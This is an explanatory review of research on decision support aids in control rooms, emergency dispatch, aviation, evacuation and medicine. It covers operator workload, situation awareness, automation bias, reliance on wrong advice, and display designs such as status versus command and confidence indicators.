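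In the flood, the aid recommended a temperature for the cooling water and revised it as the reactor changed. To follow this advice, operators had to keep returning to the same control while other alarms sounded. Abbas and colleagues report that participants found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommended values precisely. Even if each recommendation is correct, an aid that needs frequent attention is poorly suited to an operator who is already fully occupied.

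Some errors were unrelated to the advice. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a screen, because both buttons were blue. Changing the colour of one button would have prevented this error and takes much less work than building an influence diagram.

The coloured alarms may have helped too. According to Amazu and colleagues, the group without them was slower than the other groups, opened more screens than necessary and sometimes worked through the wrong procedure before finding the right one. That group also gave alarm prioritisation by far the lowest helpfulness ratings, but these are weak evidence because the group didn't have that feature.

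### Workload and situation awareness

After each fault, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the aid, and neither did the ratings for mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower with the aid (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test).

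With seven comparisons, one result at that level is weak evidence. A common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The aid may well have made the work less annoying, but the questionnaire doesn't show that it made the work lighter.

Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful the on-screen group and the AI group considered the procedures. In the supply fault, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated their procedures significantly higher than the AI group did, at 4.57 against 3.98.

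The results for situation awareness are more worrying, though they depend on how it was measured. Participants rated their own awareness after each fault, and none of the ten ratings differed significantly with or without the aid. The researchers also asked three questions during each run and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and people with the aid scored significantly lower overall. Abbas and colleagues report this lower awareness in their results, yet they write in their conclusion that the aid increased it.

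The questions are a problem because the two groups got different ones. For the first, people without the aid had to say which alarm they should check first and why, while people with it had to say what the decision support system was about. For the second, one group had to explain why the alarm had gone off, and the other had to explain the suggestion.

The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would change in the plant after the operator's action, and why. The aided group scored significantly lower on this question too, so different wording can't explain the whole result. An operator who can't predict the effect of an action will struggle to notice when it hasn't worked.

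Two doubts remain about these scores. The researchers who scored the answers could see which group each participant was in. They also asked the questions at roughly the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, by which time many participants with the aid had already dealt with the tank. Someone still working on a fault has more reason to think about it than someone who fixed it several minutes ago.

The researchers suggest over-reliance as a possible cause, but they designed no runs to test whether people would follow wrong advice. A simpler explanation is that people who receive a diagnosis do less diagnosing and learn less about the fault. Yet within the AI group, those who followed the recommended values more closely tended to score higher on awareness. This may be because more capable participants were better at both, or because entering a changing value kept people's attention on the plant,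 but the correlation can't show which.

Trust in the aid also did not always match reliance on it. One participant worked from the on-screen procedures instead of the aid, failed, and then rated their trust in the aid higher than a participant who had used it. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who ignored the aid thought afterwards that they would have done better with it.

### Smaller pupils, but little else

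Body signals could show a reduction in effort that questionnaires miss. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 people without decision support to 21 with it, and adjusted each measure for the person's baseline.

| Measure | Result with the aid | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Smaller | 0.003 |
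| Pulse | Slightly slower | 0.148 |
| Skin temperature | Slightly higher | 0.633 |
| Skin conductance | Lower in two faults, higher in the alarm flood | 0.29 to 0.47 |

Only the difference in pupil size was statistically significant, and it was similar for all three faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret this result as strong evidence that the aid reduced mental load.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value makes it look. Judging from the statistical tables, the analysis used 91 pupil readings, about three from each of 30 people, and treated each reading as if it came from a different person. But three readings from one person tend to be alike, so they contain less information than readings from three people. If the second and third readings added nothing, the p-value would be about 0.09, so the true figure is somewhere between the reported value and 0.09.

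The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The paper reports group averages that differ by 0.19 to 0.33 millimetres and describes them as adjusted for the baseline, but the group effect in the statistical table works out at only about 0.1 millimetres. The same mismatch appears for pulse, where the averages differ by seven to nine beats a minute but the table implies a difference of less than two. Most likely, the printed averages are unadjusted and the two groups already differed before the fault began.

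Light may also explain why people with the aid had smaller pupils. They looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, and their pupils would shrink if the box was brighter. The eye-tracking analysis doesn't separate the effect of light from that of mental effort.

Even if the aid did reduce effort, that isn't necessarily good. Smaller pupils could mean that an operator is coping comfortably or has stopped working out what is wrong with the tank. The lower scores on the third awareness question make the second explanation at least plausible.

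### Testing whether adaptation helps

Comparing people with and without an aid can't show whether *adapting* the aid was worthwhile. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with the aid got an earlier warning, a shorter set of instructions and values that changed with the plant's state. Any of these could explain the faster times. Isolating the effect of the changing values would have required another group that got the same early warning and short instructions, but with fixed values.

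If performance improves when an adaptive aid helps operators during periods of high workload, the help may be just as useful at other times. A fair test gives a second group the same help, for the same total time, at moments unrelated to their workload. Researchers can do this by pairing participants. If the aid switches on for one person at minutes 3, 7 and 12, it switches on for their partner at the same times, regardless of the partner's workload. A third group with no help and a fourth with constant help would show whether switching the aid on and off works better than leaving it off or on throughout.

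A short calculation shows how much timing can matter. Let T be the length of the run and p the share of it during which the operator is overloaded. Compared with the same amount of randomly timed help, a detector increases the overloaded time that the help covers by:

extra time covered = T × p × (1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an operator is overloaded for a third of an 18-minute run. A detector with 85% sensitivity and specificity would turn the aid on for 6.9 minutes, including 5.1 minutes when the operator is overloaded. Randomly timed help of the same length would cover 2.3 overloaded minutes, so the detector adds 2.8. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, it adds only 0.8. If the operator is overloaded 2% of the time, even the better detector adds only about 15 seconds.

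Adaptation is therefore most likely to show a benefit when overload is common but not constant and the detector works well. A trial with a poor detector could find no benefit even if well-timed help is valuable. Researchers should report the detector's accuracy during the trial alongside the operators' performance, so that readers can judge whether a lack of benefit was due to the detector or to adaptation itself.

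In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) had participants control simulated drones while a neural network used body signals to detect high workload in real time. Participants performed better when help came on in response to detected high workload than when they had no help or received it at random times. The comparison with random help is important because it shows that the timing itself had value.

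The benefit was larger when Wilson and Russell set the task difficulty for each operator individually than when they used a group average. This fits the later findings that workload classifiers work much better on people they already have data for. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers controlled when the task became hard and could find each person's limit beforehand. In a control room, nobody chooses when an emergency happens, and an operator's limit in a familiar exercise may not be their limit in an unfamiliar fault.

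A simpler trigger might have worked just as well. If workload rises because the task gets harder, an aid could respond to the task instead of body signals. For a drone operator, it might count the targets waiting for a decision. In a control room, it might count alarms, since the number of alarms was the most informative variable for predicting failure in *Managing the unexpected*. A body-signal trigger needs to outperform such counts before anyone asks operators to wear sensors.

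A study of AdaptiveCoPilot, a recent system, also compared it with random changes, but included only eight pilots, too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

### An alert for cardiac arrest calls

Emergency call centres provide a much larger test of decision support, with professional operators handling real emergencies. A call-taker has to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly from what a frightened caller says, so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

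Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in Copenhagen, which they report in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. Software transcribed each call live, and a machine-learning model checked the text for signs of cardiac arrest. It analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and handled the other flagged calls as usual, without an alert.

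The model alone identified 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. But the alerts made little difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests (296 of 318) with an alert and 90.5% (304 of 336) without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about seven percentage points.

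A model can outperform people and still add little to their work if it mostly catches the cases they would have caught anyway. In the group without alerts, dispatchers missed only 32 of the arrests that the model had flagged, so perfect use of the alerts could have caught at most 32 more. The improvement in the alert group corresponds to about nine arrests, just over a quarter of that maximum. The model's 85.0% does not measure this overlap, so it was a poor guide to how much the alerts would help.

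False alerts probably reduced the benefit further. Only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls, about one in eight, were confirmed arrests. A dispatcher who has heard a caller describe someone breathing normally has good reason to dismiss an alert, and after many such calls may dismiss a correct one too. That would be under-reliance, but it is understandable when most alerts are false.

An adaptive system could show the alert only when the dispatcher hasn't already recognised an arrest, but a smaller share of its alerts would be correct, because most correct alerts are redundant. In the group without alerts, excluding the 304 arrests that dispatchers recognised leaves 2,357 flagged calls, of which 32 were missed arrests, so only about one alert in 74 would be right. The proportion would be somewhat higher if the system also stayed silent when dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest. To make such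 an alert worth interrupting a call for, developers would need a model designed to find the arrests dispatchers miss, rather than as many arrests as possible.

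## Why operators follow wrong advice, and how often

The Copenhagen dispatchers may have dismissed some correct alerts because most of the alerts they saw were false. In other experiments, people instead followed wrong advice, sometimes when the evidence against it was on the same screen. Some had stopped checking, and others seem to have treated the aid as an authority or interpreted other evidence to fit its advice. In an emergency, operators may also have no time to check.

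### Watching the aid instead of the gauges

The psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which she gave 80 students a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had only these instruments, while the other half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this second group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

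Each student dealt with 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to notify students of six events and gave a wrong instruction in another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction, were even more common than these omission errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

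The students underestimated the aid but still relied on it when it was wrong. On average they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer wrong instructions, but the correlation was moderate (−0.44).

The link was stronger (0.66) for agreeing that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes. But the answer makes sense, because the joystick needed constant attention and waiting for a prompt saved the effort of looking at the gauges.

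Operators are more likely to follow wrong advice after a steady run of correct advice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitoring an automated system noticed fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Noticing a failure also changes people's behaviour more than seeing a success does. An aid in a well-run plant could go months without a visible mistake, so its operators would have little to remind them to check its advice.

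Working with a partner may not make operators less likely to follow wrong advice. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that participants followed 54% of wrong instructions, and those working in pairs did no better than those working alone.

### A fire warning without a fire

Professional pilots have more reason than students to check a warning. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the crew-alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire.

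According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that there were five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs of one.

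Mosier and colleagues also found that, when explaining their decisions, pilots tended to remember signs that had not been there. This suggests that the warning changed how they interpreted the rest of the cockpit. But their recollections don't establish when the mistake happened, because a pilot could have read the instruments correctly and filled in the missing signs later, when asked to justify shutting down an engine.

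Contrary evidence may not change an operator's decision because the operator never looks at it, looks and dismisses it, or looks without taking it in. At the formaldehyde tank, for example, an operator who believes the aid's diagnosis of a failed controller could open the valve, glance at the nitrogen flow and not register that it hasn't risen. Reminding that operator to look at the flow meter wouldn't help, because they have already looked at it.

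The pilots' behaviour in the simulator differed from the rule they believed they followed, which is a good reason not to judge over-reliance by asking operators what they would do. Acting on a doubtful fire warning may be the safer mistake, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, whereas an engine fire can destroy it. The pilots, however, said afterwards that acting on the warning was not the safer mistake. Researchers have also given pilots wrong advice about in-flight icing, mainly to compare ways of displaying the advice.

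### A robot that had already gone wrong

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a guide that had just made a mistake. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher was controlling it.

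Once a volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it go wrong.

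Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, including those in smaller follow-up tests. In one follow-up, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, but they followed it anyway. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned this instruction, but some still obeyed it.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. This is plausible, but they did not compare it with a less official-looking guide, and there are other explanations. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may still direct people correctly to an exit, and a visitor who knows only one way out has some reason to follow the robot's directions. The volunteers also knew they were in an experiment. Since the robot in the main experiment pointed to a real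 exit, the people who walked towards the dark room are better evidence of over-reliance, but there were only a few of them.

The headline result is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 people. All of them followed a robot that had made a mistake, but this is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%.

Online experiments gave different results. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people escape from a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit in 30 seconds, while a poor one wandered for 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. After a poor performance, reported trust fell by 53%, and people's choices closely matched their trust. Unlike people facing a smoky hallway, those in the maze experiments had a moment to decide whether they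 wanted the robot at all.

Wagner (2021) reports a later virtual evacuation in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that also varied what other people did. One robot led some participants all the way out, while others met a series of robots that each pointed towards the next. The table gives the share who followed the robots.

| Earlier mistake by the robot | Crowd running the other way | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
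|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by a single robot made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow it when no crowd was present, while a crowd going the other way made them 30 points less likely to follow. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people also chose the crowd over the robot. The volunteers in the smoke-filled building had no crowd to follow, so the robot was the only guide they could see. A lone operator on a night shift is in a similar position, but has training and instruments that an evacuee lacks.

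Screen experiments may understate how readily people follow advice in a real emergency, because participants at home computers are not in danger. Wagner reports that physical experiments meant to confirm the simulations have had mixed results. He also argues that evacuation robots should act with authority, because people often ignore alarms. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A commanding robot could get such people moving, but they would be just as likely to follow it to the wrong exit.

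### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect trained professionals by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

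| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced readers also rejected some good advice, giving a different rating about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right. Telling readers to trust the AI less would probably have led them to reject more of its correct suggestions as well as more of its wrong ones.

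The fall from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones overstates the harm, because part of the gap is the benefit of the right suggestions. The harm is the difference between a reader's accuracy on an image with a wrong suggestion and the same reader's accuracy on that image with no suggestion.

This wasn't an emergency either, with alarms to deal with or a patient deteriorating in front of the radiologists, so hurry can't explain why they followed the suggestions. The AI was also invented, and the researchers chose where it made mistakes. A real system's mistakes would probably cluster in difficult images, where readers are less sure, but they might also be less obvious.

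Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists the mammography experiment among several small or limited studies that suggest harm. In another of these studies, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even after they had been trained in how such systems work.

### Why the rates differ so much

The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of wrong instructions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathology experts and cites earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. Much of this gap could come from differences in what the researchers counted.

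Skitka counted every wrong instruction that a student followed, whereas Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert answered correctly without the AI and then changed to a wrong answer on its advice. Cases in which the expert was wrong both times don't count, because the AI may have made no difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid advises on 100 cases and is wrong in 20. The user follows the wrong advice in 13 of those 20 cases, and would have been right without the aid in 7 of the 13. The same behaviour can then be reported as the user following 65% of the wrong advice, or as the aid turning a right answer into a wrong one in only 7% of all cases.

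The share of wrong advice that operators follow is more useful to safety engineers because they can combine it with how often the aid is wrong. The share of all cases in which the aid does harm shows the overall damage, but it falls whenever the aid becomes more accurate, even if operators check its advice no more than before. For example, an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases can't do harm in 7% of cases, even if operators follow all its advice.

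### When there is no time to check

Rosbach and colleagues also tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first without AI and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and offset some of the loss from hurrying. Time pressure made the errors caused by automation bias larger but not more frequent. With 28 people and few wrong suggestions, the study could have missed a moderate change in frequency.

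The researchers also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI. The usual measure of this is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea. In their experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more.

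An increase like this may change an answer very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that time pressure raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.45 to 0.50, and that this estimate was 20 percentage points above the expert's own. The final answer would rise by one percentage point. A weight of around half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually gives a better one. But an expert with no time to look again can't lower the weight when the AI is badly wrong.

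A control-room operator can compromise in this way when setting a valve between two values, but often the choice is yes or no, such as whether to switch to the backup nitrogen. A small shift in the weight the operator gives the aid could then reverse the decision in a close case and make no difference in the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Both results are possible because reading advice takes time, as does checking it. A hurried operator will probably follow advice unchecked if checking it takes longer than reading it, but may ignore advice that is slow to read or on another screen, as some participants did in the formaldehyde plant's alarm flood.

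When operators get time to think also seems to matter. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on an AI if they'd had little time to look at the problem first, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time to decide after seeing its advice. An aid that gives its diagnosis the moment an alarm sounds saves time, but the operator then has no view of their own to compare it with.

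Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical workers in the US about how they use technology and what they expect from AI. The workers worried about unreliable systems, advice that doesn't fit the scene, and the loss of professional judgement. The interviews can help developers decide what to build, but they can't show whether an ambulance crew would follow wrong advice, since the pilots in the fire experiment would also have given reassuring answers.

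The paper also describes a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still completed their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, overall performance and memory of the case got worse. If the same pattern holds in control rooms, an operator under stress would still carry out a recommended valve change competently but be less able to judge whether it was right.

### More automation, less awareness

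Following advice without checking it can also leave operators less aware of the situation when the aid fails. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

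For the tank, this would put the dividing line between "the controller has probably failed" and "set the valve to 5.6". An operator given the diagnosis still has to think about the plant to work out a response, but one given the setting doesn't. This fits the formaldehyde experiment, in which people with the aid were worse at predicting the effects of their own actions.

Designers shouldn't choose a particular design based on the average, though. Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to designing by levels of automation came from work in realistic process-control simulators, and a meta-analysis of mostly simpler laboratory tasks can't refute it.

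Hou and colleagues describe how each part of situation awareness could suffer in an ambulance. If software watches the patient's vital signs, the crew may miss a subtle change. If it flags a danger without explaining why, they may not understand what the change means. If it tells them only the next step, they may not think about how the patient's condition is likely to develop. Hou and colleagues base this argument on earlier research, and the interviews didn't measure these effects.

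### Losing the skill to do without

Operators who rely on an aid may also get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted in 1983. The clearest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Sánchez reports that the share of examinations with a finding fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth, in examinations done without the software after doctors had begun using it routinely. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in the patients, the workload or the way the hospitals chose who got the software could explain part of the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign rather than an established effect.

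In a randomised trial of 685 patients, the same software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while in use. A doctor who nearly always has it would probably still find more adenomas than before, even after losing some skill.

The trade-off is less favourable for emergency operators. A colonoscopist without the software faces the same kind of examination as usual, but an operator is most likely to lack good advice during an unfamiliar fault, when the task is hardest. However, emergencies are rare enough that many operators have little practised skill to lose. Their ability to diagnose a fault depends more on simulator training than on what the aid does from day to day.

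### When following makes sense

The students in Skitka's experiment performed better with the aid than without it, despite the wrong instructions they followed. They handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the group with only instruments. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, but lost about two on the events it missed and about four on the events where its instructions were wrong.

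Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If an error caused by the aid does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. Shutting down an engine by mistake is worse than pressing a button late, so the overall score on a laboratory task is weak evidence of how useful the aid would be in an aircraft.

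Real AI has also done much better in mammography than one would expect from the invented suggestions. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two-reader system. They correctly cleared healthy women just as often, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases to study the effect of wrong advice, while the Swedish trial measured the results of advice that was usually good.

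*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that people rely on an AI appropriately only if they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. By this standard, someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system isn't relying on it appropriately, even if the results are excellent. The standard is sensible for a person with time to think, but an operator with 30 seconds may have no way to tell good advice from bad. Following an aid with a strong record could then be the best option.

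The same review warns against using trust scores instead of measuring behaviour. Little of this research involves experts, as 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices.

Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4, an older language model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Some of the physicians may not have known how to question it, but many must have seen better answers than their own and ignored them.

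### When false alarms stop people listening

Frequent false alarms are a well-known cause of under-reliance. People who have heard many of them may ignore the next alert, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This effect depends heavily on the share of alerts that are true, which was about one in eight in the Copenhagen trial.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines with an aid that marked suspicious areas. The aid was right on 83% of images throughout, but it gave false alarms on 12% of mine-free images in one block and 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines.

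People didn't ignore the aid when its false-alarm rate was higher. Those who hadn't been told about the change became more willing to report a mine, and trust was about the same at both rates. People who had been told the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more and kept a steadier standard for what counted as a mine.

This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect. Half the images contained a mine, so 45 of the aid's 57 alerts (79%) were true even at the higher rate. The participants also got no feedback during these blocks, so they couldn't be sure which alerts were false. In practice, a dispatcher usually finds out within seconds that an alert is false, for example because the caller's husband is breathing normally. An operator who silences a false alarm ten times a shift also learns that it is false.

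The aid didn't make people more accurate. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it. An aid about as accurate as its user can help only if the two make different mistakes and the user can tell which of them to believe.

### How much checking is worth

A calculation shows when an operator's checking improves on simply following the aid. Let p be the share of advice that is right, c the share of wrong advice the operator catches, and r the share of right advice the operator rejects. Assume that an operator who catches wrong advice goes on to make the right decision, and that one who rejects right advice makes the wrong one. The share of correct decisions is then:

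correct decisions = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

A hypothetical group of operators catches 60% of wrong advice and rejects 3% of right advice. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, they make the correct decision 95.15% of the time (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60).

| Advice that is right | Correct decisions if operators always follow it | Correct decisions if they check it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96.63% |
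| 95% | 95% | 95.15% |
| 70% | 70% | 85.9% |

Checking adds almost 16 percentage points with the weakest aid and almost nothing with the one that is right 95% of the time. With the best aid it does harm, because the operators reject nearly 30 pieces of right advice in every 1,000 to catch six wrong ones. Checking increases the number of correct decisions only when:

p < c ÷ (c + r)

For these operators, that limit is 0.60 ÷ 0.63, or about 95.2%.

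The aid in Skitka's study was right on 88 of the 100 events, so students who always followed it would have scored 88. The students also watched the gauges, yet they scored only 88.67.

The calculation gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes in an emergency seldom do equal damage. Suppose that rejecting right advice does one unit of damage, perhaps because it only loses a minute, and that following wrong advice does ten. Always following the 99% aid would then do 100 units of damage in 1,000 emergencies. Checking its advice would do about 70, so checking would be worthwhile even though it leads to more wrong decisions.

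It also assumes that operators check a good aid as carefully as a poor one, but the experiments on complacency suggest that they don't. If the operators caught only 35% of wrong advice, as the students did, the limit would drop to about 92%, and operators who checked the 95% aid would do slightly worse than the aid alone.

An aid can be accurate on average but much less reliable in some kinds of emergency. Suppose that one emergency in ten is unusual, and that the aid is right in 70% of those and 97.8% of the rest, or about 95% overall. Operators who checked everything would decide correctly 95.2% of the time. If they followed the aid in ordinary emergencies and checked it only in unusual ones, they would decide correctly 96.6% of the time and have far less checking to do. But someone, or the aid itself, would have to recognise an unusual emergency while it was happening.

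## Ways of presenting advice that reduce over-reliance

A good display can help operators tell when an aid's advice is doubtful, which would let them reserve most of their checking for unusual emergencies. It can also help them notice sooner that wrong advice isn't working. But anything extra on the screen takes time to read, and a pilot may have only ten seconds to act.

### Stating a condition or giving a command

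A status display shows the problem, such as "nitrogen supply failed", and the operator decides how to respond. A command display shows the action to take, such as "switch to the backup". Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared these displays in simulated flights through icing.

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane (the small horizontal surface at the back) stall and stop producing enough lift. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by pushing the nose down, but recovers from a tailplane stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps. Because these recoveries are nearly opposite, a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

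The experiment had 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a display showing where the ice was, and one had a display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

Right information improved performance with either display. Wrong information made both groups do worse than pilots with no aid, and it did the most harm when it came as a command or when the icing was unfamiliar. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give figures for the size of the effect, although they don't separate the two displays. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without the aid, 18% of the time with right information and 89% of the time with wrong information. For an aid that is right 70% of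 the time, this gives an overall stall rate of:

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% ≈ 39%

By this rough estimate, the pilots would have been safer without the aid. It would have had to be right about 83% of the time for them to be equally safe with it.

The pilots also had little to check the aid against. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot can't always see the tailplane. The operator at the formaldehyde tank has a flow meter to check the aid against, so naming the fault may protect more there than it did in the simulator.

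A status display leaves the operator to work out the response, which takes time but gives them a chance to notice a mistake. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that it may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, make an exception for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, and accept that a command will sometimes lead to the wrong action.

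Giving a command without naming the fault makes sense when delay is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is wrong in 10% of emergencies, and that naming the fault stops 30% of operators from following the wrong advice. Naming the fault then prevents three failures in every 100 emergencies. If the extra thinking makes operators act too late in more than three of every 100 emergencies, the command is better. Operators who have several minutes to decide are unlikely to be late that often, at least when the response is well practised.

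### Showing how confident the aid is

Knowing that an aid is right 70% of the time doesn't tell a pilot whether its current diagnosis is right, so the display needs to show the aid's confidence in each diagnosis as well as its overall accuracy.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing decision aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

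They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This may be the most useful result for emergencies, because operators can recover from many wrong decisions if they notice them soon enough. At the tank, an operator who has seen "controller failed, 60%" has a reason to watch whether the flow rises after opening the valve.

Other studies of uncertainty displays have had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 paper by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which information about uncertainty improved decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites one study in which showing high uncertainty significantly reduced users' trust, and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the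 system's overall accuracy. Lower trust helps only if it leads people to reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

A confidence figure can also be wrong. At the tank, a stuck flow meter could make the aid show high confidence that the controller has failed. The operator would then have more reason to follow the wrong advice than if the aid had shown no figure. Developers should therefore compare the displayed confidence with how often the aid is right, including on faults it wasn't designed for.

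Operators can probably read the aid's confidence from a number or a coloured bar in about a second, so displaying it is one of the least time-consuming ways to reduce over-reliance. A word such as "unsure" may be even quicker to read, and it doesn't imply that the aid can distinguish 71% confidence from 74%.

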